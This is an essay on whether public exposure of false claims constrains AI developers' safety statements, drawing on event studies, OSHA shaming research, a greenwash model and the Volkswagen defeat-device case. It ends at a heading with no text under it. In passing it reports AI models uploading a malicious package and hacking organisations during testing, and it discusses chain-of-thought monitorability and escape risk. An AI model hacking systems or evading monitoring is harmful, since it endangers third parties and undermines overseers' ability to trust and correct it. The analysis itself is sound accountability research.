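# Does public exposure of false claims constrain AI companies' safety statements?

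## What it means for exposure to constrain a safety statement

Companies that build advanced AI models make many public claims about safety. They describe the tests a model went through before release, promise to publish certain reports, and announce that a model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Any such claim, whether about a product or about how the company works, is a safety statement. Much of what the public knows about safety practice at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals comes from these statements, because the training runs, test results and logs that would confirm or refute them stay inside the companies. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in September 2026, when it set up a scheme for reporting misbehaviour by its own models. It wrote that decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". An analyst at the research firm Omdia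 welcomed the scheme but pointed out that it "remains internal and voluntary", according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

An exposure occurs when someone outside a company's control publishes evidence that one of its safety statements is false or misleading, or that the company has stopped honouring it. That person may be a journalist with leaked documents, a researcher who repeats a test, or a former employee. Exposure constrains safety statements if companies that have suffered it, or fear it, keep what they say closer to what they do than they otherwise would. The hard part is establishing how closely their statements would have matched their conduct without exposure or the fear of it.

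### Commitments, frameworks and system cards

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary public commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the learned numbers in a model) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. The sixth commitment, the most useful to outsiders, is to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, with the company's safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

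The Associated Press reported on the day the commitments were announced, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, noted that the companies had also not explained how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. They also thought it unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation.

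At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies partly closed the gap between testing and release. The UK government listed sixteen signatories, including Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which levels of capability are dangerous and which safeguards each level requires. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. Under the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, companies agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to describe how they will stay below them. They also commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation would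 be enough. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

The report a developer releases with a model, called a system card or model card, describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, often at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics from jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to deception of users in coding tasks, and its section on preparedness, OpenAI's word for its work on severe risks, begins on page 71. According to the table of contents, evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, fill about four of the seventy pages before that section. For most of the other pages, readers depend on OpenAI's account of its own tests.

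### Facts, promises and assessments

These documents mix three kinds of statement, and a critic needs different evidence against each.

"We monitor all our training runs" is a claim of fact. It is false if even one run was unmonitored when the company made it, and a company can be wrong in good faith about its own systems. Anthropic corrected a February risk report after the discovery that 133 million contractor chats had run with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An automated review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A claim about all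 runs or all chats can be no more reliable than the company's knowledge of them, and an outsider can't test it without the logs or an insider's help.

A company that says "We will publish a report with each model" is making a promise, which it will later keep or break. The promise implies that the company intends to keep it, and it is a lie only if that implied claim is false when the company makes it. A company may promise sincerely in 2023, then release a model without the report two years later because a rival is about to release first and its own evaluators need another month. It has then broken its promise, and the public has lost something it was counting on, but the company did not lie in 2023. Such a breach is easy to show, since the report is either there or missing, but bad faith is much harder to prove because the evidence is in messages and minutes from the time of the promise.

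The same is largely true of standing policies. OpenAI has a policy against grading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The concern is that enough of this grading could make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI later reported that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept the policy as something it still "aim[s]" to do, which makes a violation hard to prove.

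Whether a company has breached a commitment can depend on the wording. The White House reports are due only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is in scope. If it means the day of release, a company whose new model trails a competitor's doesn't have to report. Under the Seoul text, which is looser still, companies' approaches to meeting its goals "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the change in public. The paragraphs that count as approaches include the one with the pledge not to deploy, so a company could drop that pledge, publish its reasons and argue that it had kept its commitment.

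"This model is below the risk threshold" is a judgement about what a model could do in the wrong hands, usually based on incomplete tests. It can fail in several ways. The model may have the dangerous capability after all, the evidence may never have supported the judgement, whatever the model can do, or the company may not have believed what it said. Showing one of these does not show the others, and the company can nearly always reply that its judgement was reasonable given the evidence it had. The Seoul signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not settle who would make that assessment.

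Companies have reasons to judge leniently. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the policy's older version, in which crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Brittney Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the pressure. Gallagher objects that the party with most to gain from a release both defines what is safe enough and decides whether the model meets that definition. Both may be right, but an outsider without the test data cannot tell whether a lenient judgement was sound.

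Some assessments are not based on a threshold. Anthropic, for example, judged some incidents "more serious" than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. In one of these incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. A reader might dispute Anthropic's judgment but could hardly prove it false.

### What a company can do once exposed

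Suppose a company states that it monitors every training run, and a researcher shows that it monitors only four-fifths of them. The company can make the statement true by monitoring the rest. It can correct the claim to say four-fifths. It can withdraw the claim or make it vaguer, for example by saying that it monitors runs "as appropriate". Or it can change nothing, and deny the finding or wait for people to lose interest. Companies also combine these responses, for example by correcting this year's claim and leaving the subject out of next year's system card.

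Of these responses, only the change of conduct reduces the risk directly. Customers, employees and regulators can learn about the risk from a correction, though, and some of them may act. Small corrections are routine and do a company little harm. For example, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows that, one day after publication, the company removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. A company has much more to lose by correcting a claim that customers or legislators have relied on.

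When a company responds to exposure by replacing a false claim with a vague one, exposure has constrained the statement, but the public knows less than when it had a claim to check. Defensive silence means saying less, or speaking more loosely, to avoid being caught out. Companies already have vague wording to use, such as "as appropriate", which occurs four times in the Seoul commitments.

A higher expected loss from exposure need not improve a company's conduct, because the company can make a false claim vaguer instead of making it true. The expected loss is the chance that someone exposes the claim multiplied by what the company would then lose. A company that thinks only of money compares this with the cost of making the claim true and the goodwill or sales it would lose by using vaguer wording, then picks the cheapest option. Suppose monitoring every run costs $10 million, vaguer wording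 costs $2 million, and the expected loss from exposure is $1 million. The company makes the false claim. If better investigators and angrier customers raise the expected loss to $5 million, the company switches to the vague claim, because $2 million is still less than $10 million. Getting the runs monitored would require making monitoring cheaper or making vague wording more expensive too, as a large customer can do by insisting on specifics.

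Firms that nobody has exposed make the same calculation. Criminologists call a punishment's effect on the person punished specific deterrence, and its effect on others who might do the same thing general deterrence. For safety statements, specific deterrence means that the exposed firm is more careful next time, and general deterrence means that its competitors are more careful too. Exposure can have the first effect without the second. For example, a company might correct its claim in full while its rivals conclude that detailed claims are a liability. Journalists and researchers can examine only a small share of what companies say, so most of any industry-wide improvement from exposure has to come through general deterrence.

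### Why the effect is hard to establish

Exposure usually coincides with other pressures, which makes its effect hard to isolate. OpenAI's reporting scheme of September 2026 is an example. Two months earlier, according to ABC News, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked into the start-up Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. The heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown in AI development, and SB 53 had been in force since January. Any of these could have prompted the scheme, as could worry among OpenAI's own staff or a wish to look better than a competitor. Since the companies disclosed the incidents themselves, it is not clear that exposure, in the sense of publication by someone outside their control, played any part.

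Publicity often causes lawsuits, which makes it harder to decide how much credit publicity deserves when a company changes its conduct. If an article leads to a lawsuit and the lawsuit leads to a change, a journalist deciding whether to publish can reasonably count that change as an effect of the article. But a government deciding whether it can rely on publicity instead of law should count only changes that would have happened without a court.

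If fear of exposure leads a company's lawyers to strike a false claim from a draft, outsiders never see it. An industry might have few scandals because exposure scared companies into honesty, because they were honest all along, or because they lie and never get caught. A rise in exposures is also ambiguous, since it could come from more false claims or from better investigators.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Outsiders can notice when a promised report is missing, but they can't see whether a company monitored a training run as it claimed. Broken promises will therefore turn up more often than false claims of fact, even if companies are equally careless about both. People tend to remember exposures that led to hearings or resignations and forget those that the company ignored.

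Some evidence partly overcomes this problem. When an investigator names some companies but not similar ones, the unnamed companies show roughly what would have happened without the exposure. With hundreds of exposures across many industries, researchers can compare firms statistically and separate the market's reaction from fines and damages. Internal documents occasionally record why a company changed course. A firm that reverses itself within days of an article, before any court or regulator has acted, was probably responding to the article.

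## What studies measure about the cost of being exposed

### When a false claim pays

Leave vague wording aside for the moment. A company that cares only about money will prefer a false claim to an honest one when

gain > chance of exposure × (legal losses + reputational losses)

The gain is how much more the company earns by making the false claim than by making an honest one, including whatever it saves by not making the claim true. Legal losses are fines, damages and settlements. Reputational losses, also called the reputational penalty, come from customers, investors, employees or suppliers who deal with the company on worse terms after the exposure, or stop dealing with it.

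A hypothetical company gains $40 million by falsely claiming that outside experts tested its product. If exposed, it would pay $20 million in fines and damages and lose $180 million in business, for a total of $200 million. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the expected loss is $20 million, so the false claim is profitable. With a one-in-four chance, the expected loss is $50 million, which is more than the gain. Without the lost business, the company would lose only $20 million even if exposure were certain, half of what it gained. More journalists and better tests could not deter the false claim in that case, though heavier fines could.

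A lot therefore depends on the size of the reputational penalty, which no court record contains. Economists have mostly estimated it from share prices.

### What shareholders lose

In an event study, researchers take the change in a company's share price in the few days around a piece of news and subtract the change they would have expected anyway. If a share that normally moves in step with the market falls 2% while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value gives roughly what investors think the news will cost. The researchers then subtract fines and damages and call the remainder lost reputation, though it also includes anything else they failed to subtract.

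*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began over misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, firms lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Of that loss, about a quarter was the price falling back to where honest accounts would have put it, and about 9% was expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, which was more than seven and a half times the legal penalties. For each dollar of inflated value, a firm lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation.

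All these firms had been caught by an authority that could charge them. The number that escaped is much harder to estimate. Karpoff and colleagues found that the number of enforcement actions was 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts in those years. That would put the chance of getting caught at 40%, or at 80% if half the restatements were innocent, but they call these estimates very rough. Neither count includes firms that misstated their accounts, never restated them and never drew a regulator's attention.

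The result for pollution is very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that firms caught breaking environmental law also lost market value, but by about as much as their legal penalties. The asset manager Mirova gives the figures in a digest of the study with the same title. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148. First reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value and the loss in share value averaged 0.62%, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. When the researchers dropped cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

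*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reran and confirmed the original analysis, then repeated it on more recent cases. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant on average. The newer cases are relevant because the original sample ends before social media and most sustainable investing, which might be expected to make a bad reputation more costly for polluters.

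Accounting fraud and pollution differ in many ways, so comparing the two studies can't show why one is so much costlier. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017), a British study, is better suited to that question because its sample includes both kinds of victim. In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out over years, through an investigation, then charges, then lawsuits, and researchers have to add up the share-price falls along the way. In Britain between 2001 and early 2011, financial regulators normally published nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so the study could measure the reaction to a single announcement. It started with 341 enforcement announcements, kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries, and excluded cases where news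 had leaked, the compensation was unspecified or something else had happened to the firm, which left 40. For each, it estimated the share's normal relation to the market over the preceding 260 days and measured the abnormal return from the day before the announcement to the day after.

Shares fell by an average of 1.68% more than expected. Fines and compensation came to 0.27% of market value, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%, around nine times the fines alone. Shares fell by 2.62% in the 26 cases where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, for example through unsuitable mortgage policies or misleading advertisements. In the other 14 cases, the misconduct harmed people who did not trade with the firm, as when a bank neglected the rules against money laundering. Shares in those firms rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Larger fines don't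 explain the difference, since fines were a slightly bigger share of market value in the 14 cases.

Fourteen is a small number, and a true loss of about 2% in the money-laundering group would still fit the data. But the difference between the groups is statistically significant, and it persisted when Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded. They also considered whether investors were just pricing in the profits a firm would lose by ending the misconduct. If so, losses should have been larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, and they weren't.

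The most likely explanation is that people punish a company when they fear it will do the same to them. A lender who learns that a firm falsified its accounts has reason to charge more for the next loan, and a saver who was sold a bad policy has reason to buy the next one elsewhere. A paint factory's customers, however, get the same paint at the same price whether or not the factory has poisoned a river. Some may leave in disgust, but on average too few do for it to show in the share price. Consistent with this explanation, the reputational penalty for accounting fraud was larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that a partner trusts the firm to honour without court enforcement.

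Wehrly argues in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that if total penalties should match the harm done, legal penalties need to be larger where reputational penalties are small. Armour and colleagues similarly concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should penalise harm to third parties much more heavily than harm to customers or investors.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Share prices measure what being exposed costs a firm, but not general deterrence, the effect of that exposure on other firms. The best evidence on general deterrence comes from *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), a study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator.

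OSHA inspects less than one percent of the workplaces it regulates each year. When inspectors find violations, they issue citations and a penalty. In May 2009, headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press, and named the employer, the violations and the penalty. In a 2017 draft of the study, Johnson gives the example of a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in a region that already used the $40,000 threshold. The plant received penalties of $73,275 in April 2009, and the local paper ran the story on the day of the release.

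OSHA publicised the worst workplaces, so comparing them with all the others would be misleading. A regression discontinuity design instead compares plants just above and just below the penalty cutoff for publicity. A plant with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but the second is far more likely to appear in the newspaper. If something changes abruptly at the cutoff, publicity is the likely cause. The design would fail if employers or inspectors deliberately kept penalties just below that level, but OSHA never announced the cutoff, and plants on either side had similar inspection histories and union presence.

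Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. Later inspections found 0.40 fewer violations each, against an average of 2.3, when the first plant's penalty fell just above the cutoff. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, or 73%.

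The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, but the effect is big for a page of text. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, compares it with earlier research in which an inspection cut later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. The effect shrinks with distance, to 0.66 fewer violations among all same-industry workplaces within 50 kilometres, but that area contains many more workplaces. Adding up the effects across them, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. That calculation depends on some assumptions and starts from a figure he gave in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, that about 311 inspections of same-industry workplaces within 31 miles follow a release.

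Researchers see violations only where inspectors go. If the most dangerous plants cleaned up and had fewer accidents, inspectors would visit them less often, and the plants they did visit would no longer be comparable. Johnson therefore checked inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which do not depend on accidents or complaints. In those inspections, penalties at nearby workplaces fell by a similar amount, though the result is less certain. Injuries also fell, which would be hard to explain if only the paperwork had improved.

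The evidence is weaker for the publicised plant itself. Later inspections found fewer violations there too, but the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Johnson excluded inspections triggered by a complaint, referral or accident. A plant that has just paid a large penalty already has reason to improve, so a newspaper story may have less additional effect.

Johnson argues that neighbouring workplaces responded because employers feared their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, or could leave. Managers might instead have learned from the release which rules OSHA was enforcing, but violations of rules it did not mention fell by as much, in number, as violations of those it did. To test his explanation, Johnson split the country by union strength. In counties where unions were common, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations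 per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres. Where unions were rare, the effect was zero. Dividing states by whether they have right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by barring contracts that make workers pay union fees, gives similar results. According to the draft, the effect depended on whether unions were strong in the area, not on whether the particular workplace had one. These findings fit Johnson's explanation but do not prove that unions caused the difference, because areas with strong unions also differ from other places in their industries and politics.

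Customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about widespread violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

These press releases were an unusually strong form of exposure because they reported official findings. An inspector had been inside the plant, cited specific rules and set a penalty, so the employer could hardly dismiss the story as a misunderstanding. A neighbouring employer who read it learned both that OSHA was active in the area and that the press might take an interest. The publicity itself does seem to have mattered. Small local papers were more likely to cover a release than large ones, and at workplaces between 5 and 50 kilometres away,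 violations fell by 1.29 per inspection where the main newspaper served few postcodes and by 0.42 where it served many. However, every case of exposure in this study began with an inspection, not with a journalist working alone. OSHA also publicised the employers' conduct, and they had not necessarily made any claim about safety. Employers could avoid such publicity only by improving their conduct or by not getting inspected.

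### When a penalty produces silence

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, worked out when the threat of a penalty leads a company to stay silent to protect itself. They define greenwash as publishing good news about environmental performance while withholding the bad, so a claim can be greenwash even if every word is true. For example, the cruise line Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the equipment on 3 of its 26 ships.

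In the model, a firm has two projects. Each is either a success, worth u to the firm, or a failure, worth d. Investors know from the firm's general record that a project succeeds with probability r. The manager has learned each project's result with probability θ, but investors can't tell whether the manager knows it. The manager can disclose or withhold results but cannot lie. An activist investigates any firm that announces only one success. If the firm has concealed a failure, the activist catches and punishes it with probability α. The penalty is P, so the expected penalty for selective disclosure is α × P. The activist never punishes a firm for admitting a failure or for staying silent.

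In this example, u = 100, d = 0 and θ = 0.5, and the manager knows that one project succeeded and the other failed. The activist catches one greenwasher in five, and being caught costs the firm 500, so the expected penalty for greenwashing is 100. The table shows firm value, after any expected penalty, for each of the manager's options at two firms, one with a middling record (r = 0.5) and one with a very good record (r = 0.9).

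| Manager's choice | Middling record, no penalty | Middling record, penalty | Good record, no penalty | Good record, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce only the success | 133 | 50 | 182 | 90 |
| Announce both results | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Announce nothing | 67 | 67 | 164 | 155 |

Without a penalty, both firms announce only the success. With a penalty, the firm with the middling record does best by announcing both results, and the firm with the good record does best by announcing nothing.

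This happens because investors interpret silence according to the firm's record. When a firm with a good record says nothing, they think the manager probably has no results yet, which would make the two projects worth 90 each, or 180 in total. They lower that to 155 because the manager may be hiding a failure. Admitting the failure would reduce the firm's value to 100. When a firm with a middling record says nothing, investors start from only 100 and have more reason to suspect hidden failures, so they value it at 67. The manager therefore gains by disclosing the success, even if that means mentioning the failure too.

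A weaker penalty would not have this effect. If the expected penalty were 20, the middling firm would still get 113 by announcing only its success, which is more than it would get from full disclosure. Once the expected penalty reaches u − d, here 100, selective disclosure is never worthwhile, and the firm chooses between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. It stays silent if r is above 1 / (2 − θ), which is two-thirds when θ = 0.5.

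That threshold rises with θ. If the manager of the firm with the good record had a 95% chance of knowing the results, investors would take silence as a bad sign and value the firm at only 62, so the manager would announce both. The penalty is the same as before, and the only difference is that the manager can no longer pass for someone who doesn't know the results. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for policies that encourage firms to adopt environmental management systems, which keep managers better informed.

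Some evidence outside the model suggests that companies do stay silent in this way. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which many managers responsible for social programmes said they did little or no self-promotion, partly for fear of looking self-serving. They also observe that activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, while Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention. These are anecdotes, and a manager might keep quiet out of modesty. In the model, projects succeed or fail whatever the activist does, so it cannot show whether pressure improves conduct. The manager must also either give a verifiable result or say nothing, whereas a real company can be vague. *Strategic Environmental Deception*, a 2026 paper on polluting firms, cites newer theory in which managers can also choose ambiguous language. Vague wording should appeal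 to managers more than silence when it still suggests good news and gives a critic nothing definite to refute.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers make safety statements about harm to their customers and about harm to everyone else. A business that buys access to a model wants to know whether the model will leak confidential files or delete a database. If the developer misleads the business about that, the business is in much the same position as the British savers with unsuitable policies, and can be expected to react as they did. But in the gravest cases developers write about, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or escaping its developer's control, most of the victims will never have had a contract with the company. Evidence from pollution and money laundering suggests that a developer exposed for a false claim about those risks should expect a small reputational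 penalty, or none.

There are some reasons to doubt this bleak conclusion. A weak one is that customers and investors would be among the victims of a pandemic. This gives a customer little selfish reason to switch developers, because one customer's switch barely changes the risk. A stronger reason is that a company caught in a false statement about pathogens has shown that it makes false statements, so its customers may doubt what it has told them about their files. The British cases hardly test this, because a bank that neglects its money-laundering checks has not usually lied to its depositors. A false claim can also both deceive customers and harm strangers, as Volkswagen's claims about its diesel cars did. The distinction between trading partners and third parties is therefore probably less sharp for false statements than for pollution, though no study here measures by how much.

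A large enough disaster can also cost a company sales, whoever the victims are. Johnson cites research showing that BP's fuel margins and volumes fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the sea. But that was a reaction to a disaster, and a safety statement is useful before one, when people can still act on it. At that point, a critic can usually point only to a missing report or a disputed test.

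Employees may be a stronger source of pressure. Johnson's results suggest that publicity works where workers have bargaining power. AI researchers don't get theirs from unions, but those whom rivals are eager to hire can threaten to leave. The comparison is imperfect because the workers in his study were protecting themselves from injury, while a researcher who resigns over a bioweapon safeguard is mostly protecting strangers and may give up a lot of money.

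The size of Johnson's effect almost certainly does not carry over to AI companies. The press releases he studied reported a regulator's findings, and rival employers knew that an inspector could visit them next. A journalist with leaked documents has no power to inspect other companies. False safety claims are probably also less likely to be exposed than accounting fraud, which leaves traces in books that auditors and regulators can demand to see. An AI developer's logs mostly stay inside the company.

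Lyon and Maxwell's numbers are only illustrations, but their mechanism seems to fit AI developers. It requires that critics punish selective claims more than silence, and that outsiders cannot tell a company that knows of a problem from one that has not looked. The second condition often holds for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may not know what its model can do. If Lyon and Maxwell are right, harsher criticism of selective safety reports would first silence the developers with the best reputations, because people already assume that their undisclosed results are good. Regular system cards counteract this, because when a company has published a test result for its last four models and omits it for the fifth, readers have reason to think that it ran the test and disliked the result.

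## Car makers: the Volkswagen defeat device and the fuel-consumption gap

Statistical studies estimate the average cost of exposure, but they do not follow a company from publication to a change in its behaviour. Two exposures in the car industry are documented well enough to do that. Both came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, and both showed that cars performed far worse on the road than in the official laboratory test. One concerned emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, from Volkswagen diesels in the United States. Volkswagen admitted within sixteen months of the report that it had cheated, and it agreed to pay about $20 billion. The other concerned fuel consumption in Europe, where the gap between official and real figures kept growing for years while the ICCT reported on it annually.

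### How the cars detected a test

A car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and California's Air Resources Board has its own approval process. To get these approvals, the maker runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds, and reports the emissions. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers developing a diesel for the American market concluded that they could not meet a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy.

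In a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen later admitted writing software that checked whether the car's movements matched the official test schedules. The software ran the emissions controls in full if they matched and cut them back otherwise, which raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as 35 times the limit. Under American law, such software is a defeat device. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with larger engines that clean their exhaust with a urea solution. Using less of the solution on the road allowed a smaller tank and more room in the boot.

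Some engineers objected to the defeat device in 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. When some cars began to break down in about 2012, engineers suspected that they were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers made the device better at recognizing tests by adding software that also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. In about 2014, Volkswagen added this software to cars already on the road through an update, and told customers that the update would improve their vehicles. Volkswagen marketed these cars as "clean diesel", and the supervisors responsible knew that the claim was false.

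### Sixteen months of explanations

West Virginia University received only about $69,000 for the research that exposed Volkswagen, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven on five routes in California. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. When the two dirtiest cars ran on rollers at California's own laboratory, one emitted about half the limit and the other a little over a third.

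The researchers accused nobody in their May 2014 report. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and warned against drawing conclusions about other models. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two dirtiest were Volkswagens. An ordinary car buyer would have learned little from the report, but officials at the California board understood it and began asking Volkswagen for an explanation.

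Volkswagen employees had learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force. In April the task force briefed a manager on what it might cost the company if the device were discovered, including substantial fines for each car. Managers decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate. In October, Volkswagen employees told the California board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the results. In December the company began recalling cars for a software update that it presented as a fix, but California's follow-up tests found only a limited improvement.

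Volkswagen's decision to keep lying made some financial sense. It had been selling these cars for more than five years, and much of the penalty would depend on cars it had already sold. Confessing would have made that penalty almost certain, while concealment left some chance of escaping it. Heavy fines, which may deter companies from cheating, can therefore also give a company that has already cheated a reason to keep quiet.

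American regulators gave Volkswagen a reason to stop concealing the defeat device when they threatened not to certify its 2016 models. The company could not sell those cars until the regulators were satisfied. A company that needs no permit to sell its product would not have faced that pressure.

Even this threat failed when the regulators relied on the company's word. In January 2015 the California board refused to approve the 2016 models with the larger engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and the board approved the cars the next day.

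With the smaller engine, the board did its own testing and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's managers still hoped to get the 2016 models approved. On 18 August 2015 they signed off on a script that continued the concealment, for use at a meeting with the board the next day. At the meeting, an employee defied instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers than on the road. A manager admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, while giving the false impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September.

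The road tests were probably indispensable, since regulators had been approving the cars for years based on laboratory results. But Volkswagen responded to the published findings with more than a year of excuses. It confessed after regulators had tested the cars themselves and put future sales at risk, and the confession began with an employee who would not say what the company wanted. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers, said in a presentation that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and the California board "carried the torch".

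### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the two trading days after the EPA's notice. The fall partly reflected expected fines, compensation and repairs in the United States and elsewhere, since the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to pay $14.7 billion over the cars with the smaller engine and $1 billion over those with the larger one. In January 2017 it agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The settlements total $20 billion for about 590,000 cars, or roughly $34,000 a car.

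The criminal fine would have been much higher without the payments to customers. Prosecutors estimated the financial loss that Volkswagen had caused and halved it to allow for the risk of losing at trial, which left $8.5 billion. Under the sentencing guidelines, the minimum fine was double that amount, about $17 billion, partly because senior staff had taken part and employees had destroyed documents. Prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation, then subtracted $11 billion that the company had already agreed to pay to customers and an environmental fund.

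Much of this money compensated people who had bought the cars. Nearly $3 billion of the 2016 settlements went to environmental projects, which was the closest part to a payment for harm to other people. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions in 11 major vehicle markets* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2017) estimates that excess nitrogen oxides from diesels killed 1,100 people in the United States in 2015. Cars and other light vehicles caused only about 100 of those deaths, and lorries and buses caused the rest. If Volkswagen had harmed only the people who breathed the exhaust, and not its customers, it would probably have paid much less.

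A federal grand jury indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017. Agents had just arrested one of them in Miami, and he later received a seven-year prison sentence. The Justice Department believed the other five were in Germany.

Exposure did not immediately stop Volkswagen from making false statements. On 2 November 2015, during the scandal, the EPA issued a second notice, about the larger engines. The company replied the same day that it had installed no software in them "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". Seventeen days later Audi's representatives conceded to the EPA that the engines had a defeat device, and in 2016 they conceded more. Volkswagen had already suffered most of the reputational damage it had to fear, but it still issued a false denial when it had a separate secret to protect.

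### The effect on other makers and on the air

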